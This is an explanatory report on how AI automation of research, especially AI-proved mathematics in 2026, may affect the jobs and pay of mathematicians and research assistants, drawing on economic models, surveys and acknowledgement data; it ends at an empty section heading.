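# What Happens to Jobs and Incomes When AI Automates Research and Other Expert Work

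## What it means to automate research work

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. For two centuries it mostly changed physical and clerical work, such as weaving, harvesting and arithmetic. Artificial intelligence has extended it to expert work, including research-level work, which produces results new to a field and usually takes a doctorate or equivalent experience. Economists have asked how much faster science and technology will advance because of this change. How it will affect the work and incomes of mathematicians, programmers, translators and other experts is a separate question, because research can speed up a great deal whether the people who used to do it end up better paid or out of a job.

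As of December 2026, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. These systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Specialised systems also predict the shapes of proteins and suggest new materials, although people still have to make and test the materials.

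### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists usually divide a job into tasks before asking how automation will affect it. A researcher's tasks include choosing questions, finding results, checking them, explaining them to others, training junior colleagues and taking responsibility when a result is wrong. The mix varies a lot by field. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) lists the steps of a study that uses US government records: thinking up the question and a way to answer it, getting approval from the Census Bureau, gaining access to a secure data centre, learning how the databases work, writing the statistical code, testing the findings and clearing them for release. To develop a cancer drug, researchers have to identify a mutation, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound in cells,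 animals and people. An AI system that only writes code would take over a good part of the census study but very little of the drug project.

A machine substitutes for a worker if it lowers demand for that worker's labour, and complements the worker if it raises demand. The same machine can do both. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains that in the standard model people and machines compete within each task, and the employer picks whichever is cheaper. Across tasks they are complements, because the product needs every task done. A car factory that gets better at welding, for example, still has to install the brakes. So a program that writes statistical code may substitute for the assistant who used to write it and complement the professor who decides which analysis to run.

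The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the version of this framework that most later work uses. In it, automation affects workers in three ways. First, machines take over tasks, so employers need fewer people for them, an effect called displacement. Second, output becomes cheaper, so buyers want more of it, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks. Third, technology creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, such as developing apps and piloting drones.

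The balance among these effects depends partly on how good the machine is. Acemoglu and Restrepo have warned about "so-so" automation, in which a machine is just cheap enough to replace a worker but barely improves on what the worker did. Workers lose the task, but prices hardly fall, so there is little extra demand to offset the loss. A much better machine can leave workers better off, provided that some of the work is still theirs. New tasks are the hardest part to forecast, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues knew of no academic work that tries to predict new occupations systematically. They also point out that in the basic models, displaced workers move straight into other jobs, perhaps at lower pay, whereas real people spend time unemployed and may lack the skills employers want.

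### When cheaper work means more jobs

Suppose a machine doubles what each worker can produce. If buyers then want twice as much, employment stays the same. If they want three times as much, it grows by half, and if they want only slightly more, it shrinks by almost half. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, considers a competitive industry, where higher productivity leads directly to lower prices. The number of workers equals the quantity people buy divided by the output of each worker, so better technology adds jobs when the elasticity is above one and removes them when it is below one.

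Cotton cloth went through both phases. During the nineteenth century output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but people came to consume a hundred times as much cloth, so employment in the mills grew. By the later twentieth century productivity was still rising, but employment was falling. US makers of broadwoven textiles employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and foreign trade explains only part of that loss. Bessen attributes the change to saturated demand. When cloth is expensive, many people own a single set of clothes, so they buy much more when the price falls. Once they have full wardrobes and curtains, further price cuts increase sales only slightly.

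We can't read the elasticity of demand for proofs or protein studies off a chart like this, and funders, who pay for much research, do not behave like shoppers. Bessen's result also assumes that technology makes each worker more productive but never removes the worker altogether, which Bessen thinks was the usual course of automation in the past. If a machine makes something with no human labour, even a hundredfold rise in sales creates no jobs in making it. The effect of AI on jobs therefore depends largely on whether any human step remains, and on how much that step delays the rest.

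### The hundred-day project

Take a research project that needs 100 days of one person's work. AI makes 80 of those days nearly free and nearly instant. The other 20 days remain, so the project now runs five times as fast, and five is the limit. Making the AI a thousand times better at what it already does gains almost nothing. Taking ten days off the remaining 20 doubles the speed-up to ten. Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. The 20 days are a bottleneck: work that holds back the whole output unless it expands too, however cheap everything else becomes. (Restrepo gives the word a stricter meaning in his model of wages, which has a section of its own below.)

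The effect on employment in this example depends on demand for research. Each researcher can now finish five projects in the time one used to take. If funders want five times as many projects, all 100 researchers keep their jobs, but if they want only twice as many, the field needs only 40 researchers.

Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how tight the bottlenecks are in real research, using hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In the median field, output behaved roughly like a harmonic mean of the inputs, a kind of average in which the low values dominate. The harmonic mean of one and infinity is two. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) explained that, by this logic, making half of the tasks in cancer research perfect, instant and free would only double progress.

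The estimate comes from differences among people on research teams, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also argues that statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have advanced ten times faster since the software arrived. This is only an impression, as Jones more or less concedes, because nobody has a good measure of progress in economics.

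The maximum speedup rises steeply as AI takes over more research tasks. Assuming harmonic bottlenecks and that machines initially account for a third of research spending, Jones calculates that infinitely capable machines could speed up progress at most fourfold if they took over a quarter of the tasks researchers now do, and at most 225-fold if they took over nine tenths. These limits are higher than the hundred-day arithmetic would give because automation both removes the delay from the automated steps and frees money for more work on the rest. They also assume, generously, that microscopes, particle accelerators and all other research machines improve without limit along with the AI. Pure mathematics and software design could accelerate enormously because they consist almost entirely of thinking, but drug development and particle physics have to wait for experiments.

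In the same model, when machines get better at tasks they already do, those tasks become cheap, and a laboratory with a fixed budget spends a larger share of it on people. When machines take over more tasks, that share falls. The number of new tasks AI takes over is therefore a greater threat to researchers' pay than how well it does its present ones. Jones said in the San Francisco talk that "bottlenecks save labor," but this applies to researchers as a group, and someone whose only skill was an automated task may get none of the money.

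For a whole economy, the corresponding figure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than the owners of capital. If AI lowered it far enough, many people could no longer rely on wages for a living. This is the usual argument for linking AI to a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every individual with no income test or work requirement.

### From exposure to lost jobs

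Most published forecasts start from exposure, which is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do, not of how many jobs will be lost. Exposure tends to be higher in well-paid occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report high exposure for 5.5% of jobs in rich countries and 0.4% in poor ones, a pattern that would be odd as a forecast of unemployment.

It is a mistake to add up a job's tasks as though they were independent. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans asks when that would hold. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents may give more care to strategy, and a better and cheaper service may attract more clients. Or the firm may have less legal work to hand out and keep fewer lawyers. In *O-Ring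 Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model the hopeful case, in which workers use the freed time to do the remaining bottleneck tasks better. Labour income can then rise under partial automation, and the usual exposure scores overstate displacement.

Pay and headcount can also move in opposite directions. Gans, drawing on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, gives the example of software that takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping. The clerk still handles the exceptions and the difficult clients. Fewer people can do that job, so those who can may earn more. If software takes over the hardest part of a job, more people qualify for what is left, so employment may grow while wages fall.

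Employers also decide whether the remaining tasks still make up a job. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that labour markets price whole jobs, so the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate an automated task from the rest. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows how a senior position can survive intact while the less expert position that covered the automated task disappears. In research, people often learn the trade in that less expert position.

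Much confusion about AI and jobs comes from running together four dates that may lie years apart:

- **Capability:** a machine can do the task.
- **Cost:** the machine does it more cheaply than a person, counting everything needed to put it to work.
- **Adoption:** employers actually use it.
- **Displacement:** people lose jobs, hours or pay.

The share of tasks that AI can do may be much larger than the share worth automating. In Jones's model, a laboratory uses a machine only if it produces more output per dollar than a researcher does, so it may adopt a mediocre but very cheap system before a brilliant and expensive one. For computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates that automation is technically feasible for 80% of tasks. After accounting for the cost of fitting a system to each business, it finds that only 23% of worker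 tasks, weighted by pay, are both feasible and worth automating. General-purpose models may need less fitting, which would narrow the gap.

Adoption depends on law, professional rules, ethics and habit, none of which exposure scores include. Displacement may begin with reduced hiring rather than layoffs. TechInformed reported on a study by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT, but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a 13% drop in hiring of that age group at American companies that adopted AI, and effects of less than 1% in Denmark. These results predate the strongest systems of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to the size of later effects. They do suggest looking first at hiring of young workers, since layoff counts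 don't include people who never got a first job.

The sections below date each occupation on this scale, as far as the records allow.

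## Mathematics, where AI began proving major theorems in 2026

Mathematics is the first research field in which AI systems have overtaken people at the most prestigious task, proving theorems. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof, so a capable AI system faces few other obstacles to producing new results. In 2025 a Google model reached gold-medal standard in a competition for secondary-school students. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the field's most important open problem.

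### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed 80 years ago, asks how many pairs in a set of dots on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians thought the best known arrangement was close to optimal, so they tried to prove that rather than look for a better one. The model used algebraic number theory, a different branch of mathematics, to find one. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal two months later, would have accepted the result into any journal "without hesitation", according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*.

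In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a statement in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than a century. OpenAI followed at the start of August with ten results from several fields, including an example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite structure can approximate. Anthropic then published a result about prime numbers that its model had found while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution, but it was proved three months later.

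On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down and produce infinite values. It is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The announcement started a dispute over how much credit belonged to human mathematicians who had been working on the same approach. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved a stronger version, in which the equations break down without any outside force acting on the fluid.

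On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results. Aaronson (2026) counts 372, while *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) refers to more than 700 solutions. The counts may differ because some papers settle several problems. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers cannot efficiently find even slightly better approximate answers to many optimisation problems than known methods give. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Scott Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

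Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Valiant's VP≠VNP conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two similar formulas for a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large grid with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, and Valiant thought that the permanent always needs far more. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's lower bound on the operations needed for the permanent is slightly stronger than OpenAI's.

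In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of famous open problems to count how many were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, mathematicians solved about three a year, none with AI. In 2026, 13 were solved, all with AI. This count somewhat exaggerates the change, because AI companies deliberately target famous problems and because the 13 include a proposed theory of quantum gravity, which belongs to physics.

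Most mathematicians spend their careers on less famous questions, and AI can now do that work too. Ronnie Cheng finished a specialised paper in matroid theory, a part of combinatorics, and before releasing it gave the same project to an AI system called Danus. Danus solved the problem with an equivalent proof, without having seen Cheng's. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, considers this experiment more alarming than the counterexamples to famous conjectures, because papers like Cheng's make up most of the field.

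### What a proof costs

The best price estimate comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions are not online. Working mathematicians contribute ten problems at a time, all of which they have already solved. For the second batch, the organisers tried four AI systems built on models that were public by 28 May 2026, and experts refereed the answers. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that for seven of the ten problems, the referees judged at least one answer essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

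The four systems solved seven problems between them, so someone using only one might have solved fewer. The price also leaves out the experts who chose the problems and judged the answers. Weinreich objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded the project, including research grants for the referees. However, the models were already old by December, and newer ones can do much more.

Harder problems cost far more. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, writes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort reportedly used up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing. The amount of human labour also varied. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's reporting that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated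 attempts. Typing one prompt is very little labour for an expert to sell. Alpöge did a great deal of work, but it was one person's work on a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

One graduate student or postdoc who answered a survey in the autumn compared the costs as an administrator would, setting 2,000 worth of computing against a postdoctoral grant of 40,000 a year. A university short of money might treat the two as equivalent, even though a postdoc also teaches, referees, advises students and learns to become a professor.

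### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a public lecture in July 2026 on what mathematicians are trying to achieve. Tao started from the simplest possible goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and repaired it each time it went wrong. Chasing solutions alone brings in a flood of false proofs, so someone has to verify them. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so someone has to explain it. An explained proof may still have no effect on the field. The result is a pipeline of five stages:

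1. Proof generation, in which someone finds an argument.
2. Verification, in which someone confirms that it is correct.
3. Exposition, in which someone writes it so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Publication, in which editors and referees accept it and colleagues begin to use it.
5. Canonicalization, in which the field finds the right general form of the result and the right proof, and puts them into textbooks.

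Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. It also produced the well-organised theories that AI companies trained their models on.

Until recently, rewarding only the first stage, proving theorems, worked well enough because someone who proved a hard theorem had usually also developed a new technique, understood it, taught it to students and started other people working on it. Proving theorems therefore served as a stand-in for everything else a department might want. Tao expects AI to break this link, in line with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it directly.

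He calls the change a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. Journals, prizes, rules about who was first, hiring and promotion all date from a time when proofs were scarce. The number of theorems a job candidate had proved used to reflect years of skilled effort, but now it may reflect access to a good model. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) want committees to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring. Tao suggests that journals refuse a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

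The later stages are bottlenecks, like those in the hundred-day project. If finding a proof becomes nearly free, the field can advance only as fast as people verify, explain and absorb what the machines produce. In Jones's model of a laboratory with a fixed budget, cheap machines leave more money for people at the bottleneck. Mathematics lacks part of that mechanism because referees are volunteers who get little credit. More proofs can add to their workload without raising anyone's pay. The bottleneck would support jobs only if universities or funders started paying for this work.

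### How many of the stages AI has reached

AI systems have clearly reached the first two. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Pagel, no human has read those lines. Mathematicians still accept that the hypothesis is true, because of how Lean checks proofs.

A computer can confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, but someone still has to make sure that the final line states the intended theorem. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed four things within a day. First, the formal statement, which specialists had vetted earlier, matches the Riemann hypothesis. Second, the code compiles without errors, which dozens of people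 checked on their own machines. Third, two independent tools showed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code is exactly the vetted statement. Fourth, several separately written checkers accepted the proof, which makes it very unlikely that the proof exploits a fault in Lean.

People did this checking by examining one statement and running some programs, without reading the argument. AI also speeds up the translation of existing mathematics into Lean. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and that the only mathematics humans wrote was a one-line statement of the goal.

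Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The computer's check of the Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the written proof is correct. The Riemann proof doesn't have this problem, but only because it has no written version.

AI did worst at exposition in 2026. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable account of the Riemann proof and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped to write a human version of the unit distance result, told The Washington Post that the best models spend too long on the easy parts and rush the hard ones. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games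 Conjecture impossible to read without AI help. Tao adds that polish can itself be a fault, because people writing up a difficult argument tend to slow down or apologise at the hard step, which warns readers to pay attention.

Even so, AI-assisted results already vary widely in how well people understand them. On the day of the Riemann announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new ones by how well people had digested them. The result about a simpler set of fluid equations ranked first and came with a readable paper. The stronger Navier–Stokes result ranked second, with a paper whose strategy was clear but which still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof ranked last. The readable paper had three human authors, so it is evidence of what mathematicians can do with AI rather than of what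 AI can explain alone.

Lehalle (2026) writes in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that automated submissions have overwhelmed journals so badly that several have stopped evaluating new manuscripts. But AI can also do part of a referee's job. On 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft, but readers using AI models found problems in it and wrote to Vakil within about eight hours.

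Nobody has yet shown that AI can do canonicalization without people. OpenAI's proof that a non-sofic group exists connected earlier papers by the mathematicians Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. After OpenAI published it, Kun and Thom quickly wrote a simpler version and built on it. Thom said that the new concepts emerged when people engaged with the proof. Doing the same work for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could take years.

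An AI solution may also remove people's reason to do that job. Tao (2026) warned on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The problem's value lay in what mathematicians would learn while trying to solve it, since fluid engineers did not need the answer. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, gives a small example involving only people. He once announced a theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof, hoping that someone younger would. Nobody had an incentive to, because he had already received the credit.

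### What early-career mathematicians expect

Tao, Tsimerman and most other prominent people in this debate have secure jobs. Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 people who do not, between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States.

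Of the 266 people who answered, 186 (69.9%) said their probability of continuing in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months. This doesn't mean that seven in ten will leave, because a lower probability may still be high. One respondent, for example, planned to carry on for now but be ready to change careers later.

The sample is not representative, and Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. The three researchers asked people they knew to pass the form to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats. People with strong feelings about AI, whether enthusiasts or pessimists, were probably more likely to fill it in. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI's release of 6 October, and all of them before the Riemann proof. Opinions may have become gloomier since then, but the survey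 can't show it.

In their written answers, some respondents feared that universities would use AI as a reason to hire fewer professors. One thought it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise, because the field would need more people to keep up with AI. Others worried more about the standard for getting a post than about the number of posts. If hiring committees keep counting papers, candidates may need dozens. One respondent foresaw "a big class struggle" over who can afford the best models.

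That worry has some basis, because the lowest-paid people in the profession often buy the AI tools their next job may depend on. Of the 181 respondents who answered a question about AI subscriptions, 62% paid for one themselves. Departments or universities paid for 23%, advisers or research groups paid for 20%, and AI companies gave free access to 12%. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

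Some respondents did not want the job that AI would leave them. One disliked the "maximum AI" version of mathematics enough to consider leaving. Another saw no point in going to seminars if no individual's work would matter. If they left, the field would lose them even though economists would not count them as displaced by a machine. Another respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that AI could now do easily. The next section covers the loss of such training work for research assistants.

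### Who would pay for the work that remains

In August, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk titled "The End of Mathematics" to a meeting of about 40 leading mathematicians in OpenAI's offices. He described a worst case in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts, and their knowledge dies out. Litt thinks this outcome is unlikely, but that mathematicians have to act to avoid it.

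After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that the role left to people is understanding. If people understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers, they could use them in many new ways, some of practical value. A company might pay for that, unless an AI model can do the understanding too, a possibility that Aaronson raises.

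Many people compare mathematics with chess, which people still play even though computers have dominated it for decades. The comparison gives reason to expect that people will keep doing mathematics, but much less reason to expect that they'll earn a living at it. Chess professionals have an audience that wants to watch people play. Very few people would pay to watch someone prove a theorem, so mathematicians can't expect much from a human premium, the extra that buyers pay because a person made something.

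In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) give the fullest answer on funding. They expect mathematicians to become interpreters and stewards of a shared body of knowledge. They also expect that students will still want human teachers and that applications, including AI safety, will need mathematicians. Some posts, they note, depend on endowments that donors gave specifically for mathematics and that universities generally cannot redirect. Governments have long supported pure mathematics for the sake of knowledge and could continue. People with doctorates in mathematics have also found good jobs outside universities.

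Teaching is the most solid of these, because universities already pay for it. *Math after AI* also treats it as central, and points out that state salaries for pure research are fairly recent: the Medici supported Galileo, Fermat practised law and Newton worked at the Royal Mint. But universities could pay for teaching without paying for research. Even if student numbers held up, a university could keep every calculus class and replace professors who have time for research with lecturers who have none.

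The other sources are weaker. Etingof and Gerovitch say that a "noticeable share" of posts depends on endowments, but give no figure. Inertia in the university system can postpone cuts but gives no one a reason to create new posts. Mathematicians have done well outside academia, but that was when employers could not buy analytical skill from an AI company. Etingof and Gerovitch admit that no meaningful long-term prediction is possible.

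Bessis wants mathematicians to get more credit for making results clear. In what Bessis calls the theorem economy, they get their reputations, and so their jobs, mainly for being first to prove something, and explaining a result earns much less credit. Tao agrees and wants more prestige for exposition and refereeing. If hiring committees followed this advice, the existing money would go to different people, which could help good explainers but would not increase the total. The change also depends on university administrators, who set the number of posts, agreeing that explanation is worth a salary.

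Weinreich argues that people will not be content to digest machine proofs, because mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it out, and because checking a flood of AI papers sounds boring. Weinreich also asks why a university should pay anyone to type prompts, and how mathematicians could ask politicians for money if research did not require mathematicians. Weinreich proposes total opposition to AI in mathematics, with some posts reserved for people who avoid it and extra weight for AI-free papers in promotion decisions.

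The same universities would pay for this, using money they already spend. A department could adopt the policy next year, but it would have to justify it to an administration that sees other departments produce more results for less money. *Math after AI* raises the practical question of whether an AI-free paper could cite a theorem that AI had proved. After the Riemann proof, the answer would affect a large body of number theory that assumes the hypothesis. Weinreich has still found support. The Association for Human Mathematics, which grew out of the essay, had about 700 members by late September.

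The Leiden Declaration, an open letter published in June 2026, has many more supporters and makes more modest demands. More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Its 23 recommendations include disclosing the use of AI, giving proper credit to earlier work, and keeping authorship and responsibility with humans. Such rules reserve a role for people in the literature but do not fund it, although a funder that required a responsible human author would create some demand for one.

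The security specialist Bruce Schneier and a co-writer took a calmer view in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026). They argued that AI had so far found counterexamples or applied known techniques in new places, but had not built a substantial new theory. Sergiu Klainerman of Princeton made a similar case in October. He compared Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's theory changed the field. If AI can produce proofs like Abel's but only people can produce theories like Galois's, universities have a good reason to keep paying mathematicians.

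Events since August have weakened this argument without settling the question. Moshkovitz reported that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a completely new and bizarre kind of code. The Riemann proof appears to draw on most of the advanced number theory of the past half century, but nobody has read it, so nobody knows whether it also contains a new theory. Jobs that depend on AI lacking this kind of creativity are not secure, since even Schneier and his co-writer guessed that AI would acquire it "sooner rather than later".

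Borretti (2026), in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, expects AI to take over the remaining roles one by one, becoming better than people at choosing problems, teaching and organising the theory. Borretti also expects firms that wait for a human to understand the results to lose to firms that don't. The forecast has no date, and the unreadable proofs of November are evidence against it for now. Its economic point is still hard to answer, because a buyer who only wants a working device or a true statement has no reason to pay for human understanding. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, when they could decide what they want to happen. Mathematicians can decide what to study, but they mostly don't control how many of them are employed.

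AI companies could also employ mathematicians. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI who helped organise the August meeting, described futures in which hundreds of people work together on a problem with AI, or use it as physicists use particle accelerators, or select from its discoveries as museum curators do. The first two could employ many people if someone funds the equipment. Klainerman proposes a consortium of universities to provide powerful AI tools while protecting unpublished ideas. This would make academics less dependent on AI companies, but it would compete with salaries for research budgets.

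### No measured fall in jobs yet

On the scale of capability, cost, adoption and displacement, mathematics passed the capability point during 2026. The First Proof prices suggest that it passed the cost point for many ordinary research problems by early summer. Adoption is well under way among the young. In the survey, 227 of the 268 respondents answered a question about which tasks they use AI for, and most of those who skipped it use AI very little.

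Displacement has not yet appeared in any figures on academic posts, doctoral admissions or grants, so the evidence consists of individual decisions. Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career, and announced on receiving the Fields Medal that he would take leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Ken Ono left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, and told an audience of students and researchers at Berkeley in September that they might be entering "a profession that might not even exist". Such moves show that AI companies want some very good mathematicians, but are weak evidence about the prospects of an average one.

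A fall in hiring would not be visible yet, because universities usually hire mathematicians in a yearly round, and most people who started a post in autumn 2026 had accepted it before the Navier–Stokes announcement. If departments and funders cut back, the first signs should be fewer posts advertised for 2027 and fewer new doctoral students that autumn, while tenured professors keep their jobs.

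## Research assistants and laboratory scientists

Research assistants clean data, write code, search the literature and prepare appendices. AI systems can now do much of this in minutes, so assistants seem more likely than others in research to lose work early. Economists often thank their assistants by name in working papers, the versions they circulate before journal publication. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, used these acknowledgements to look for signs of displacement. Economists who reported using AI thanked more assistants per paper than those who did not.

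### Assistants in economics papers

Fourie collected 56,585 records from 24 series of working papers, dating from January 2015 to October 2026. Universities, central banks and research institutes run 23 of the series, and the other is the economics section of the online archive arXiv. Fourie compared papers by the same economist, allowing for field, outlet and date, because an economist with large grants may both hire more assistants and use more AI. The main comparison covers 7,243 papers from 2023 onwards by 4,604 economists. In 468 of these papers, the authors state that they used generative AI.

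Papers without a statement about AI use name an average of 0.83 assistants in their acknowledgments. Papers with one name 0.548 more assistants than other papers by the same economist and are about five pages longer, mostly in the appendix. The difference in assistants comes entirely from papers whose authors used AI for research work such as coding or data analysis, which name 0.679 more. Papers whose authors used AI only for writing name no more than usual, but there are only 68 of these.

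The overall trend also shows no collapse in credits to research assistants. In the 23 institutional series, the share of papers crediting an assistant stayed between 27% and 32% in every half-year from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six. Across all 24 series, the share crediting an assistant fell from 28% to 21%, but Fourie attributes the drop to the growing number of arXiv papers, which rarely credit assistants.

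Fourie explains the extra assistants with two opposing effects. AI reduces the hours an assistant needs for each unit of work, such as cleaning a dataset or running another statistical test. It also makes each unit cheaper, so the economist may decide to do more of them. Suppose a study has ten units that each take an assistant 10 hours, for a total of 100 hours. If AI cuts the time per unit to 4 hours, the same study takes 40 hours. The assistant would then work more than 100 hours only if the economist expanded the study beyond 25 units.

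This is Bessen's argument about cotton mills, with economists' demand for more analysis in place of shoppers' demand for cloth. The longer appendices fit this argument, since economists usually put extra tests there. But papers that disclose AI use are only about a tenth longer than the rest. Page counts are a crude measure of the work in a study, but they give no reason to think studies have grown 2.5 times. So total hours could have fallen even though the number of names rose.

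Counting names in acknowledgements doesn't measure jobs or hours worked, because an assistant who used to spend a year on one paper may now do short tasks for three and be counted three times. Fourie added up each economist's papers by year and found that credits per paper rose from 0.98 in 2022 to 1.11 in 2025, after a dip in 2023. The acknowledgements don't identify people well enough to tell whether economists hired more assistants or used the same ones on more papers. They also leave out wages and projects that economists abandoned before circulating a paper.

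Disclosure is voluntary, and authors who keep careful records may be more likely to mention both their AI tools and their assistants. The writing-only papers are evidence against this explanation, because their authors also disclosed AI use but thanked no extra assistants. But many authors who use AI presumably don't disclose it. Most of the disclosure data also comes from a few series, and leaving out papers with more than eight assistants shrinks the main estimate by about two-fifths. Economists who use AI for research probably still use assistants, but the figure of 0.548 is much less certain.

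### Economists who never had an assistant

Fourie reports that Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang (2026) compared economists with and without research assistants and found that generative AI narrowed the productivity gap between them. Those without assistants increased their share of publications in top journals. In this study AI seems to substitute for research assistants, whereas in Fourie's it seems to complement them.

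Both can be true because they concern different decisions. An economist with no grant could never afford an assistant, so when AI cleans the data and writes the code, that economist catches up with better-funded colleagues and nobody loses a job. An economist who already has assistants may use the same AI to attempt a larger study, and need another person to track down archival sources. Some figures in Fourie's data fit this account. Among single-author papers, 10.5% of those with no named assistant disclose AI use, against 6.1% of those with one. Fourie's own paper is an example. In the acknowledgements, Fourie thanks five economists for feedback and no research assistants, and states that Gemini drafted the text, GPT-6 Astra helped with the code and Claude coordinated the revision.

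Neither comparison would pick up one possible loss, which is jobs that are never created. An economist who uses AI instead of an assistant early in their career may later win a grant and see no need to hire a first assistant, and that missing job would not show up in anyone's acknowledgements.

### Routine work as payment for training

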